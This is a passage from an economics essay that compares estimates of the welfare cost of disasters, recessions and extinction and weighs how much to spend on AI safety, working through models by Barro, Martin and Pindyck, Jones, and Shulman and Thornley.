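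The 52 percent figure deserves little weight. The same method implies that people would pay 44 percent of consumption to remove continuous small fluctuations, compared with Barro's 1.5 percent. Pindyck and Wang get this result because they assume that capital and consumption are as volatile as stock prices, and they acknowledge that their simple model requires this assumption. They estimate ordinary volatility at 13.5 percent a year, whereas Barro uses 2 percent, based on consumption data. Stock prices also move for reasons that have little to do with how much capital the country has.

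Their estimates for the largest losses have the opposite problem. The postwar American data contain no such losses, so the estimates depend on extrapolating from small shocks along an assumed curve. On that curve, a loss of 30 percent or more happens about once in 5,000 years. In Barro's records, disasters that averaged 29 percent struck a typical country about once in 60 years. The two methods agree fairly well on losses of 10 to 15 percent, but for deeper losses, American stock market data give a far lower frequency than world history does.

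### Recessions as small disasters

Barro treats everything short of a disaster as ordinary variation, with good and bad years equally likely. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2022), in *Disasters Everywhere*, argue that ordinary recessions also leave lasting damage, and that the total damage is large because recessions are frequent.

They use consumption data for 17 advanced economies since 1870, leaving out the world wars and their aftermath. If growth followed a bell curve, a recession would lower consumption in its first year and growth would then return to normal. Consumption would stay below its earlier trend, but the gap would not widen. To test this, they simulate economies that behave this way, pick out the recessions, and compare them with the real ones. They need the simulation because years chosen as the start of a recession will show low growth even in random data.

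Ten years after real recessions, consumption was 3.8 percent lower than in the simulated economies. The gap was 7.0 percent after recessions that came with a financial crisis and 2.3 percent after the rest. It remained in data without disasters of the size that Barro studied, and in data from only after the Second World War. This is bleaker than Friedman's "plucking" model, in which the economy always recovers fully. The two findings are compatible if unemployment recovers fully while productivity or investment does not.

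Jordà and colleagues then calculated what people with γ = 4 would pay for a smooth path with no recessions:

| Kind of fluctuation | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|
| Bell-curve shocks only | about 1% |
| Normal recessions only | 9% |
| One recession in four is a financial crisis (average since 1870) | 12% |
| One in two is a financial crisis (since 1985) | 15% |

The often-quoted average of 15 percent comes from an earlier draft by Jordà and colleagues. The version they published in 2024 gives a range of 5 to 12 percent.

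Much of this cost is a loss in average consumption because, as Jordà and colleagues state, the smooth path also has higher average growth. In their model, consumption would grow by 2.6 percent a year without recessions, compared with about 1.9 percent in the data. With their values for γ and the discount rate, that difference alone is worth roughly 7 percent of consumption, more than half of the 12 percent cost. The result therefore depends on whether the recessions cause the slower growth. If bad news about technology or productivity causes both, preventing the recession would not restore the lost output. Jordà and colleagues assume that a policy could remove the recessions without harming the underlying trend, but they describe this as an open question.

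### What changes when economies recover

Barro's estimate of 21 percent assumes that output lost in a disaster never comes back, since most rich countries did not return to their earlier trend. But many countries grew unusually fast after their worst years, and some regained most of what they had lost.

Barro later studied recoveries from disasters with Nakamura, Steinsson and Ursúa. In the models that Barro and Ursúa describe, a country moves by chance between normal times and disaster. Disasters vary in length and depth, and growth is abnormally high for some years afterward. Because this recovery makes less of each loss permanent, disasters explain less of the high return on stocks.

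Disasters also cost less when output recovers. Suppose every disaster cuts output by 37 percent. In Barro's 2006 model with γ = 4, this costs 21 percent, the same as the historical mix of disasters. If the economy regained half of the lost ground after five years, the cost would fall to about 10 percent. If it regained everything, the cost would be about 7 percent. The cost therefore depends as much on how much of the damage lasts as on how deep the disaster is.

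If recoveries make disasters less frightening to investors, a model that must also match the high returns on stocks needs a higher γ, which raises the welfare cost again. Pindyck and Wang likewise say that allowing for recoveries would reduce their tax rates, but they don't estimate by how much.

### Choosing among several catastrophes

Each of these studies values one kind of risk. Society faces several at once, and the amounts it would pay to remove each one can't be added up, as the earlier example of two catastrophes showed. Martin and Pindyck use this to derive a rule for deciding which risks to prevent.

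For each catastrophe, let w be society's willingness to pay to prevent it and τ the cost of doing so, both as permanent shares of consumption. The first step is to convert both into units of utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes for which the following ratio is highest:

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s)

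When γ is above 1, each kind of catastrophe adds a separate amount to the expected harm, and preventing it removes that amount whatever else society does, so the benefits of different projects add. Their costs multiply because each new tax falls on people whom earlier taxes have already made poorer. As more projects are added, the product in the denominator eventually exceeds the sum in the numerator.

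Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and γ = 2. Society would pay half of its consumption to prevent the first, and prevention would cost a third of consumption. It would pay 37.5 percent to prevent each of the other two, at a cost of 20 percent each. All three projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

| Catastrophes prevented | 1 + sum of Bs | Product of (1 + K)s | Ratio |
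|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First only | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |

Preventing all three catastrophes is better than doing nothing but worse than preventing only the second and third. Starting with the most valuable project and working down the list also gives the wrong answer, since the first catastrophe is the best choice only if society can prevent just one. In general, one has to compare all combinations.

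They also apply the rule to seven real threats, using what they call rough numbers: a very deadly virus, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With risk aversion of γ = 2, the amounts society would pay to prevent each threat separately add up to 46 percent of consumption, but it would pay only 34 percent to prevent all seven. Although preventing any one of them alone is worth the cost, society should prevent only five, leaving out earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With γ = 4, the climate catastrophe joins the list and bioterrorism and storms drop off, because higher risk aversion gives more weight to unlikely but severe threats. Several of the probabilities and costs are guesses, so the list is not a guide to policy, but the exercise shows that the ranking can change with γ even when everyone agrees on the facts.

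The rule has two limits that matter for AI. If γ is exactly 1, as in some of Growiec and Prettner's calculations, the complication disappears and society should prevent every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs. The complication is also negligible when the projects are few and cheap. A program that costs 0.1 percent of GDP can be evaluated on its own, but one that costs 5 or 10 percent can't.

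Most real measures reduce a risk without eliminating it, and Martin and Pindyck show that the first reductions are worth the most. If society would pay 50 percent of consumption to eliminate a catastrophe and γ is 2, it would pay 33 percent to halve the probability. Where one measure would prevent two catastrophes, they treat the two as a single threat. For example, safeguards that stop an AI system from helping terrorists design a virus would reduce the danger from both AI and bioterrorism, so counting the benefit under both would overstate it.

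### From wars and depressions to AI

The rare-disaster approach suits an AI catastrophe that leaves most people alive but much poorer, such as a war fought with AI weapons or the sudden loss of systems on which the economy depends. For losses of the size Barro studied, his 2007 calculations imply that, with γ = 4, raising the yearly probability of disaster from the historical 1.7 percent to 1.8 percent is as bad as losing about 2 percent of GDP every year. A technology that added this much risk would have to make people about 2 percent richer, permanently, to leave them no worse off. That is a modest gain by the standards of most forecasts for AI, but the gain needed rises in proportion to the added risk for small changes, and faster than that for large ones.

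The valuation depends on AI disasters being about as deep as those of the twentieth century, whose recorded losses were well short of total collapse. The worst cases Barro and Ursua list include a 74 percent fall in German GDP by 1946 and a 71 percent fall in Russian consumption during the First World War and the civil war that followed. They warn that statistics are most likely to be missing for the worst crises, so the true losses were probably somewhat worse than the record shows. A 90 percent loss would be larger than any on record, and with γ = 4 such losses would dominate the calculation.

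The 60 disasters are also far fewer than 60 independent pieces of evidence, because 18 countries had one during the Second World War, 16 during the Great Depression and 13 during the First World War. The estimated probability would be quite different if one of these events had not happened, or if there had been a nuclear war in the 1960s. There has been no comparable AI event to count.

The evidence on recovery is even harder to apply to AI. Germany and Japan rebuilt with their skills largely intact and with trade and aid from countries that had suffered less. After an AI failure that destroyed only software and computers, people might recover in the same way, and the lower estimates of 7 to 10 percent would be the better guide. If the failure hit every country at once, after people had lost the skills that AI had replaced, there might be no outside help and much less to rebuild with. If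 AI systems kept control of the resources, the loss could be permanent, as losses are in Barro's model.

The return investors demand on stocks reveals little about how they value outcomes that nobody would survive, because they care about a crash as something that would leave them alive but short of money. Barro's figures also count only lost consumption. He notes that the losses from wars, natural disasters and epidemics would be larger if they included death, injury and disease.

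## How is a risk to people's lives turned into an amount of money?

When a catastrophe kills people as well as making them poorer, economists price the deaths using the value of a statistical life. Governments use this figure to decide which safety rules are worth their cost, and Jones has used it to estimate how much to spend on making AI safer.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million. The value of a statistical life in this example, which comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, is $10 million. The figure is only a rate of exchange between money and small risks. It doesn't mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for $10 million, and few of them could pay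 that much to escape certain death.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways of estimating the rate. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk, often about 1 in 10,000. They can also study behaviour, such as how much people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms, or how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. If workers need an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is again $10 million. American agencies rely mainly on wage studies, and European ones on surveys.

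The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) disputes a newspaper's claim that workers demand higher pay for risky jobs. Many dangerous jobs pay badly because the people who take them have few alternatives. In wage studies, researchers therefore have to compare workers who differ only in the risk they face, and their estimates depend on how well they do this. EPA (2024) also concedes that the studies behind its own central value are old and may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income."

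The round figure of $10 million for a statistical life is now low compared with the values American agencies use. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because it adjusts the value every year for prices and real incomes (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). According to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026), the health department uses $14.1 million.

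Agencies disagree about when and how to use such figures. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance, partly because of "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits," and returned to a method in line with other agencies. A month earlier, ABC News (2026) reported that EPA would stop assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone until it had more confidence in its models. EPA said it would still consider the lives saved.

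### Lost lives and lost consumption

Jones uses the value of a statistical life to set the constant he adds to the utility function. He divides that value, $10 million, by average American consumption, about $56,000 in 2023, and finds that an average person's remaining life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Such a person is about 40 and has perhaps 40 years left, so each year of life is worth about 4.5 times what she consumes in it, which is more than she could ever give up. The ratio is so high because the whole year is valued in terms of her last few dollars of consumption, which she would miss least.

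With γ = 2 and normal consumption set to 1, the utility of a year at consumption c is 5.5 − 1/c, or 4.5 at normal consumption. This puts deaths and lost output on the same scale, as Martin and Pindyck also set out to do in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. A 29 percent fall in consumption, the average in Barro's disasters, would lower a person's yearly utility from 4.5 to about 4.1. If the fall lasted for the rest of her life, it would be as bad for her as an immediate 9 percent chance of death, ignoring discounting.

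In a short-lived event, deaths cost far more than lost consumption does. At this rate, an epidemic that kills 4 percent of people costs the average person 7.2 years of consumption, while a 4 percent fall in consumption that lasts a year costs 0.04 years.

### Jones's choice between consumption and safety

Jones's model has one decision. A typical person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x. At the end of the period there is a single chance, δ(x), that AI kills everyone, and this chance falls as x rises. She chooses x to maximize

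u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here V is the utility of the rest of her life if she survives and β is the weight she gives to the future. The model leaves out people who are not yet born. (Jones's 2024 paper asks a different question, how much risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.)

At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as the last dollar consumed. If it did more good she should spend more on safety, and if it did less she should spend less. In symbols, this first-order condition is

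u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the utility of one more unit of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much one more unit of safety spending lowers the chance of extinction, and βV is what she would lose. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

x / c = E × δ(x) × [βV / (u′(c) × c)]

Safety spending relative to consumption is the product of three factors: the effectiveness of spending, the risk itself, and the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Effectiveness, written E, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

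Jones puts rough lower figures on all three. He considers it plausible that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01 percent of itself, for instance from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent, so E is 0.01. He takes 1 percent as a reasonable benchmark for the risk over the next two decades, and 180 for the value of life. The result is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or about 1.8 percent of GDP. In dollars, it is a hundredth of the $100,000 at which Jones values removing the whole risk, or $1,000 per person. With the transportation department's value for 2023, $13.2 million, the ratio of 180 becomes 236 and the answer rises to 2.4 percent.

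The effectiveness, E, is the least well supported of these numbers. The value of life is based on decades of research, and the risk at least on surveys, but nobody has measured how much a given amount of money lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. The answer is proportional to E, which is a guess, so an E of 0.001 would give 0.18 percent.

### Results from the full model

The rough sum multiplies three positive numbers, so it can never recommend spending nothing. Jones's full model can, because it spells out how the risk responds to money:

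δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ax)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and the parameter a sets how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The danger arrives after ten years, γ is 2, and the discount rate is about 1 percent a year.

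| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

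Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain numbers at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

The zeros come from runs in which even the first dollar spent on safety does less good than a dollar of consumption. Jones shows that this happens roughly when the following product is below 1:

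(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate) × (years until the danger arrives) × (value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP)

In the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. The 0.6 is the removable risk of 0.5 percent multiplied by the value of a life, which is about 120 years of consumption after discounting over a ten-year wait. If only a tenth of the total risk were removable, the product would be 0.6, and if the total risk were 0.1 percent, it would be 0.3. The zeros therefore occur when the risk is small and the way of reducing it is ineffective.

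Judging by Jones's own figures, the shares in the table seem too high. He values eliminating all the removable risk at 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of a year's GDP, more than twice that value, and eliminates only two-thirds of the removable risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model counts the effect of ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption, which is why the product above includes a factor of 10. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the product falls from 3 to 0.3 and the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. The best amount is then 8.3 percent of GDP a year for a risk of 5 percent, and reaches 15.8 percent only for a risk of 10 percent. By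 a rough calculation, the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero would rise from a third to about four-fifths.

If the spending lasts a decade, the rough calculation needs the same correction. It then justifies spending $1,000 per person in total, or $100 per person a year, which is about $33 billion a year for the whole United States.

Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified therefore holds only if the risk is well above 1 percent or safety measures work better than he assumes. Either is plausible, and Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. But his conclusion is more sensitive to the size of the risk and the effectiveness of safety measures than his table implies.

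Jones repeated his figures in a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, and said that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now." He made the estimate before he went on leave from Stanford in mid-2026 to join the Anthropic Institute, the research arm of the AI company Anthropic, a move mentioned in SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named Federal Reserve task force*.

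*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, is mainly about growth. Jones argues that production depends on a chain of tasks and that the hardest ones to automate hold back the rest. These "weak links" delay the gains from AI but may bring the dangers forward, since someone who uses AI to damage one link, such as the financial system or a virology lab, can do great harm. Neither the abstract nor the summary by the journal's managing editor, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), includes a new figure for safety spending. If Jones is right about weak links, the danger could arrive before people are much richer, leaving less extra income to pay for safety.

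### The Covid comparison

To support his estimate, Jones notes that Americans "spent" 4 percent of GDP on avoiding Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He argues that if many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, spending on a similar scale is worth considering.

He acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short, whereas spending on AI safety might have to continue for a decade or more. He also acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount to spend on Covid.

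The comparison with Covid has other problems. People who stayed at home in 2020 immediately lowered their own risk, so much of the spending needed no agreement with anyone else, but nobody can lower their own risk of extinction that way. The 0.3 percent also measures the deaths that happened despite the precautions, while the benefit of the precautions is the deaths they prevented, which are much harder to estimate. Covid also mostly killed old people, so an AI catastrophe that killed people of all ages would take more years of life for the same number of deaths.

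The comparison also gives a much lower price for a life than $10 million. At today's incomes, 4 percent of GDP is $3,400 per person. Americans paid a little over $1 million for each life saved if the precautions prevented as many deaths as the virus caused, and less if the precautions prevented more. The episode is therefore good evidence that a rich country will accept a large economic loss to avoid deaths, but it does little to confirm the official value of life.

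### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a list of measures and check whether the list passes the cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to a road or a pollution rule. They don't try to find the best amount to spend. The list covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

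They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and judge that the measures would lower the chance of one this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. A reduction of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers her own risk of death by about 0.055 points.
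2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transportation department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end and all the costs at the start, leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though every choice in steps 3 and 4 makes that result less likely. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, exceeds the cost on its own. With a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 percent and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

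The 0.1 percentage point figure is their judgment, and they offer little evidence for it beyond calling it a low bar. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. The program would break even at about 0.06 points, so their cautious case has some room for error, but not much.

It is also less informative about AI than it seems, because well over 90 percent of the itemized costs are for measures against pandemics, including a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

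Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how far spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points takes about a third of a year's GDP, or $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect the same cut to take about $400 billion, a twenty-fifth as much. Part of the gap may be real, because they list the cheapest measures against three dangers and Jones models a much larger effort against one. But the gap comes mostly from different guesses about how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk, which neither paper measures.

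The economist Justin Wolfers brought the argument to a wider public in September 2026 with the essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* In *Behind Every Number is a Person*, Wolfers (2026) sums it up using airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them, which saves roughly 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion at $10 million each. He applies the same logic to AI and, following Jones, arrives at 1 percent of GDP a year, or more than $300 billion.

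The same logic applies to airbags and to spending on AI risk, but the evidence is very different. Engineers can count how many people survive crashes with and without an airbag, whereas for AI, economists can only calculate how effective the spending would have to be to justify its cost. At $10 million per life, spending $300 billion in a year would need to save 30,000 American lives on average, so it would have to lower the chance that everyone dies by about 1 in 11,000. In Jones's baseline, it would lower that chance by only about 1 in 30,000.

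A reader also asked Wolfers whether AI safety measures, unlike airbags in cars, would make the product work less well. If they did, the lost benefits would be a further cost that the $300 billion leaves out.

### Does a rate for small risks apply to a large one?

The value of a statistical life is estimated from risks of about 1 in 10,000 to one person at a time, whereas an AI catastrophe might pose a risk of 1 in 100, or 1 in 10, to everyone at once. One can reasonably object that the same rate of money for risk doesn't apply, especially since it leads to sums that few people could pay, such as $100,000 from someone whose share of GDP is $85,000.

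The objection is correct about some uses of the figure. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) writes that the stakes of AI run to "quadrillions or quintillions of dollars," which makes the trillions that investors might lose small by comparison. Multiplying $10 million by eight billion people does give $80 quadrillion. But the value of a statistical life is a rate for tiny risks, and this calculation applies it to certain death, which it doesn't measure. The result is not a willingness to pay, because nobody would or could pay $80 quadrillion.

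The objection is much weaker for a risk of 1 percent. The loss in expected utility is proportional to the probability of death, so a 1 percent risk is exactly 100 times as bad as a risk of 1 in 10,000. The rate becomes inaccurate only because each further dollar is harder to give up than the last. How much this matters depends on how many years people can spread the payment over. The table shows what someone with 40 years left would pay to remove an immediate 1 percent risk of death, using the utility function from earlier in this section with γ = 2 and no discounting.

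| Years over which she pays | Share of consumption at the official rate | Share she would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180% | 64% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 40 | 4.5% | 4.3% |

The impossible sum arises only if she has to pay everything in one year. If she pays over a decade, the official rate is a little too high, and over a lifetime it is almost exactly right. This supports Jones's suggestion of spreading the payment over a decade or two. His model also accounts for how giving up consumption gets harder the more one gives up, so its problem with units must have another source.

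For larger risks, the official rate and the utility function give very different amounts, however long she has to pay. If she pays over 40 years, the official rate implies that she would give up 45 percent of her consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of death, and 225 percent to remove a 50 percent risk. The utility function implies 31 percent and 69 percent.

Risk aversion has little effect here. It dominated the valuation of deep losses of output, but the amount people would pay over ten years to avoid the 1 percent risk falls only from 16 to 13 percent of consumption as γ rises from 1 to 4. For any γ, modellers have to set the value of being alive so that the utility function matches what people pay to avoid small risks, and this largely determines the amount for a 1 percent risk.

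Shulman and Thornley's argument avoids the problem of valuing large risks. Their program lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points over a decade, or 1 in 18,000 a year, and costs each of them about $120 a year. People weigh similar amounts of risk and money when they buy a smoke alarm or take a riskier job. A government that considers one safety measure at a time doesn't need to know what people would pay to remove the whole risk.

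They also check their result against the amount that health researchers consider worth paying for an additional year of life in good health. At $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, which only just covers the cost. At the older threshold of $50,000, the full program would not be worth its cost, though they believe that many of its parts still would be.

A risk that everyone shares is harder to value. A worker who accepts a dangerous job risks her own life and expects her family and friends to live on. Economists can't infer from her wage what she would pay to protect all of them at once, and she might well pay more. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for another reason. British and American officials have recommended one for deaths from cancer, which tend to be more unpleasant than deaths in accidents, and Shulman and Thornley think the same applies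 to death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. But some people may mind a danger less when nobody is singled out for it. Wage studies can't show which of these effects is larger, because they only cover risks to the workers themselves.

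## Is extinction worse than the sum of the deaths it causes?

Suppose 1,000 people live on an island. In one case, each of them has a separate 1 percent chance of dying in an accident this year. In the other, there is a 1 percent chance that a volcano kills them all. The expected number of deaths is 10 in both cases, but the accidents will almost certainly kill between 2 and 20 people, whereas the volcano will kill either nobody or everybody.

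Standard expected utility treats the two risks alike, because it adds up each person's prospects and everyone has a 99 percent chance of surviving either way. Jones's spending model does the same, because it uses one typical person to represent the whole country. This approach suits a purely selfish person, who, as Growiec and Prettner show, has no reason to care whether she dies alone or with everyone else. If her own risk of death is 1.25 percent a year and the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, she discounts the future at about 1.35 percent. Someone who values her descendants' consumption as much as her own, in a family that replaces each death with a birth, discounts it at only 0.1 percent, because only the risk of extinction affects her rate.

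### Catastrophe aversion, fairness and evolution

Some people think that harm grows faster than the number of deaths, a view called catastrophe aversion. If harm is the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, the expected harm is about 16 from the accidents and 40 from the volcano, so the islanders should pay more to be rid of the volcano. There are practical reasons for this view, since after scattered deaths the survivors can bring up orphans, run the hospital and pass on what they know. But the power of 1.2 is only an illustration, and we can't get a better number from wage studies.

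Concern for fairness can count against catastrophe aversion. Suppose two people's lives depend on a coin toss. In the first arrangement, heads kills both and tails kills neither. In the second, heads kills one person and tails kills the other. Each person has a 50 percent chance of dying either way. Someone who is averse to catastrophe prefers the second arrangement because one person always survives. Someone who thinks it unfair for one person to lose everything while the other loses nothing prefers the first, which also leaves nobody bereaved.

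A wish to spread risk evenly also conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Many people would rather give two people independent 50 percent chances of dying than let one of them die for certain. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but spreading the risk creates a 25 percent chance that both die. Anyone who is averse to catastrophe and judges only by the number of deaths would have to reject spreading the risk.

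Growiec and Prettner also draw on an evolutionary argument by the economists Robson and Samuelson that natural selection favors more caution about shared risks than about equal but independent ones. Suppose that each animal in a lineage is equally likely to leave one offspring or three. If their luck is independent, a large lineage doubles every generation and quadruples in two. If they all have the same luck, say because of the weather, the lineage triples in a good generation and stays the same size in a bad one, so it only triples over one good and one bad generation. Over many generations, lineages that avoid shared risks come to outnumber the rest. Extinction is the extreme case, since a single bad generation cancels all earlier growth.

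Natural selection may explain why people dread extinction more than an equal chance of dying while others survive. That doesn't show that a government should share this attitude, because natural selection favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they increase welfare.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra weight people put on extinction would add to the discount rate. But that would mean a society that dreaded extinction more would pay less to prevent it. In their example of a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the payment falls from 87.5 percent of consumption at a discount rate of 3 percent to 81 percent at 5 percent. Multiplying the loss from extinction by some factor, as in the island example, would represent this dread better.

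### People who are not yet born

The main argument for treating extinction as worse is that it also prevents all later lives. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. For people alive today, the step from peace to 99 percent is far larger than the step from 99 to 100 percent. Parfit thought the second step was larger once all generations count equally, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

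The value that later lives add depends on the discount rate. Suppose the world's population stays constant, everyone lives to 80, and every year of life is equally valuable. People alive today then have 40 years left on average. At a discount rate of ρ, an endless future is worth 1/ρ years for each person now alive, and the table shows how this total splits between the living and the unborn. The lowest and highest rates are the ends of Growiec and Prettner's range, and 1 percent is the rate Jones uses.

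| Discount rate | Discounted years left to the living | Discounted years of people not yet born | Cost of extinction relative to the deaths alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 38 | 462 | 13 times |
| 1% | 31 | 69 | 3.2 times |
| 5% | 15 | 5 | 1.3 times |

Future people account for very little of the loss at a discount rate of 5 percent, but for more than nine-tenths of it at 0.2 percent. With no discounting and no other threat to humanity, the loss would be infinite.

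The table assumes that only extinction prevents later births, but people who die in accidents also leave fewer descendants unless the survivors have more children to make up for it. At the 1 percent discount rate, suppose that everyone faces a separate 1 percent risk of death. If the survivors soon restore the population, the expected loss is 1 percent of 31 years, or about 0.3 years for each person alive. If they never do, the population stays 1 percent smaller forever and the expected loss is 1 percent of 100 years, or one year, the same as for a 1 percent risk of extinction. So counting future people makes the extinction risk worse than the separate risks only to the extent that populations recover from smaller losses.

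Alexandrie and Eden examine whether the population would recover after a catastrophe, using three models of how many children people have. In Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors with more land per head multiply until they reach the old limit. In the second model, social norms set the number of children families aim for, so a fall in population doesn't lead them to have more. The third, by Becker and Barro, is the standard economic model of modern fertility. In this model, a fall in population raises wages, which makes parents richer but also means they give up more income for each hour they spend on children. With the parameter values Alexandrie and Eden choose, the long-run population can fall by a larger percentage than the initial loss.

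A disaster that destroys people and capital in the same proportion leaves wages and wealth per person unchanged. Survivors then have no economic reason to have larger families, so the population stays smaller in the Becker and Barro model too.

These results weaken Parfit's argument but don't refute it. They depend on the causes of fertility staying much the same for a very long time, and Alexandrie and Eden urge considerable caution about their estimates. It is hard to be confident that today's norms about family size would still hold thousands of years after a disaster that killed most of humanity, whereas extinction is certain to be permanent.

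### One further generation in Jones's model

Jones includes future people by adding a term to what is lost if AI kills everyone. The term is the number of future people who count, multiplied by the value of each life. In his example, that number equals the present population. He values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is already about 40.

Counting this one generation raises the best amount to spend on AI safety from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP a year. In his simulations, the average best amount rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share of runs in which spending nothing is best falls from 33 to 15 percent.

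Jones calls this altruism quite limited, but it makes future people, taken together, worth about twice as much as everyone now alive. In the table, an endless future discounted at 1 percent is worth 2.2 times as much as the people now alive. So even someone who cares about every future generation would choose a figure close to Jones's if she discounts at that rate and expects a constant population.

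Jones's spending figures have the same mismatch of units as the rest of his results. Once this is corrected, counting the extra generation raises the best amount to spend in his baseline from zero to about 5 percent of GDP a year. With a risk of 1 percent and his other assumptions, spending is therefore worthwhile only if future people are counted.

### Does a larger population make the world better?

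Adding up years of life, as the table does, assumes that it is better for more people to live good lives. Philosophers call this the total view, on which the value of a history is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it. On the average view, only average welfare matters. On the critical-level view, a fixed amount is subtracted from the welfare of each life before summing, so an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds that amount.

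Suppose that 100 billion people live before some date, with an average welfare of 1, and that another 100 billion would live after it. If the later lives would also have a welfare of 1, extinction at that date loses 100 billion units of welfare on the total view, and 50 billion on a critical-level view with the level set at 0.5. It loses nothing on the average view, because the average is 1 either way. If the later lives would have a welfare of 3, extinction lowers the average from 2 to 1, so it is a serious loss on the average view too. On the critical-level view, extinction would count as an improvement if the critical level were above the welfare of the later lives.

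Economists have tested how much this matters for climate policy. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, measure the value of a history as

N^β × A

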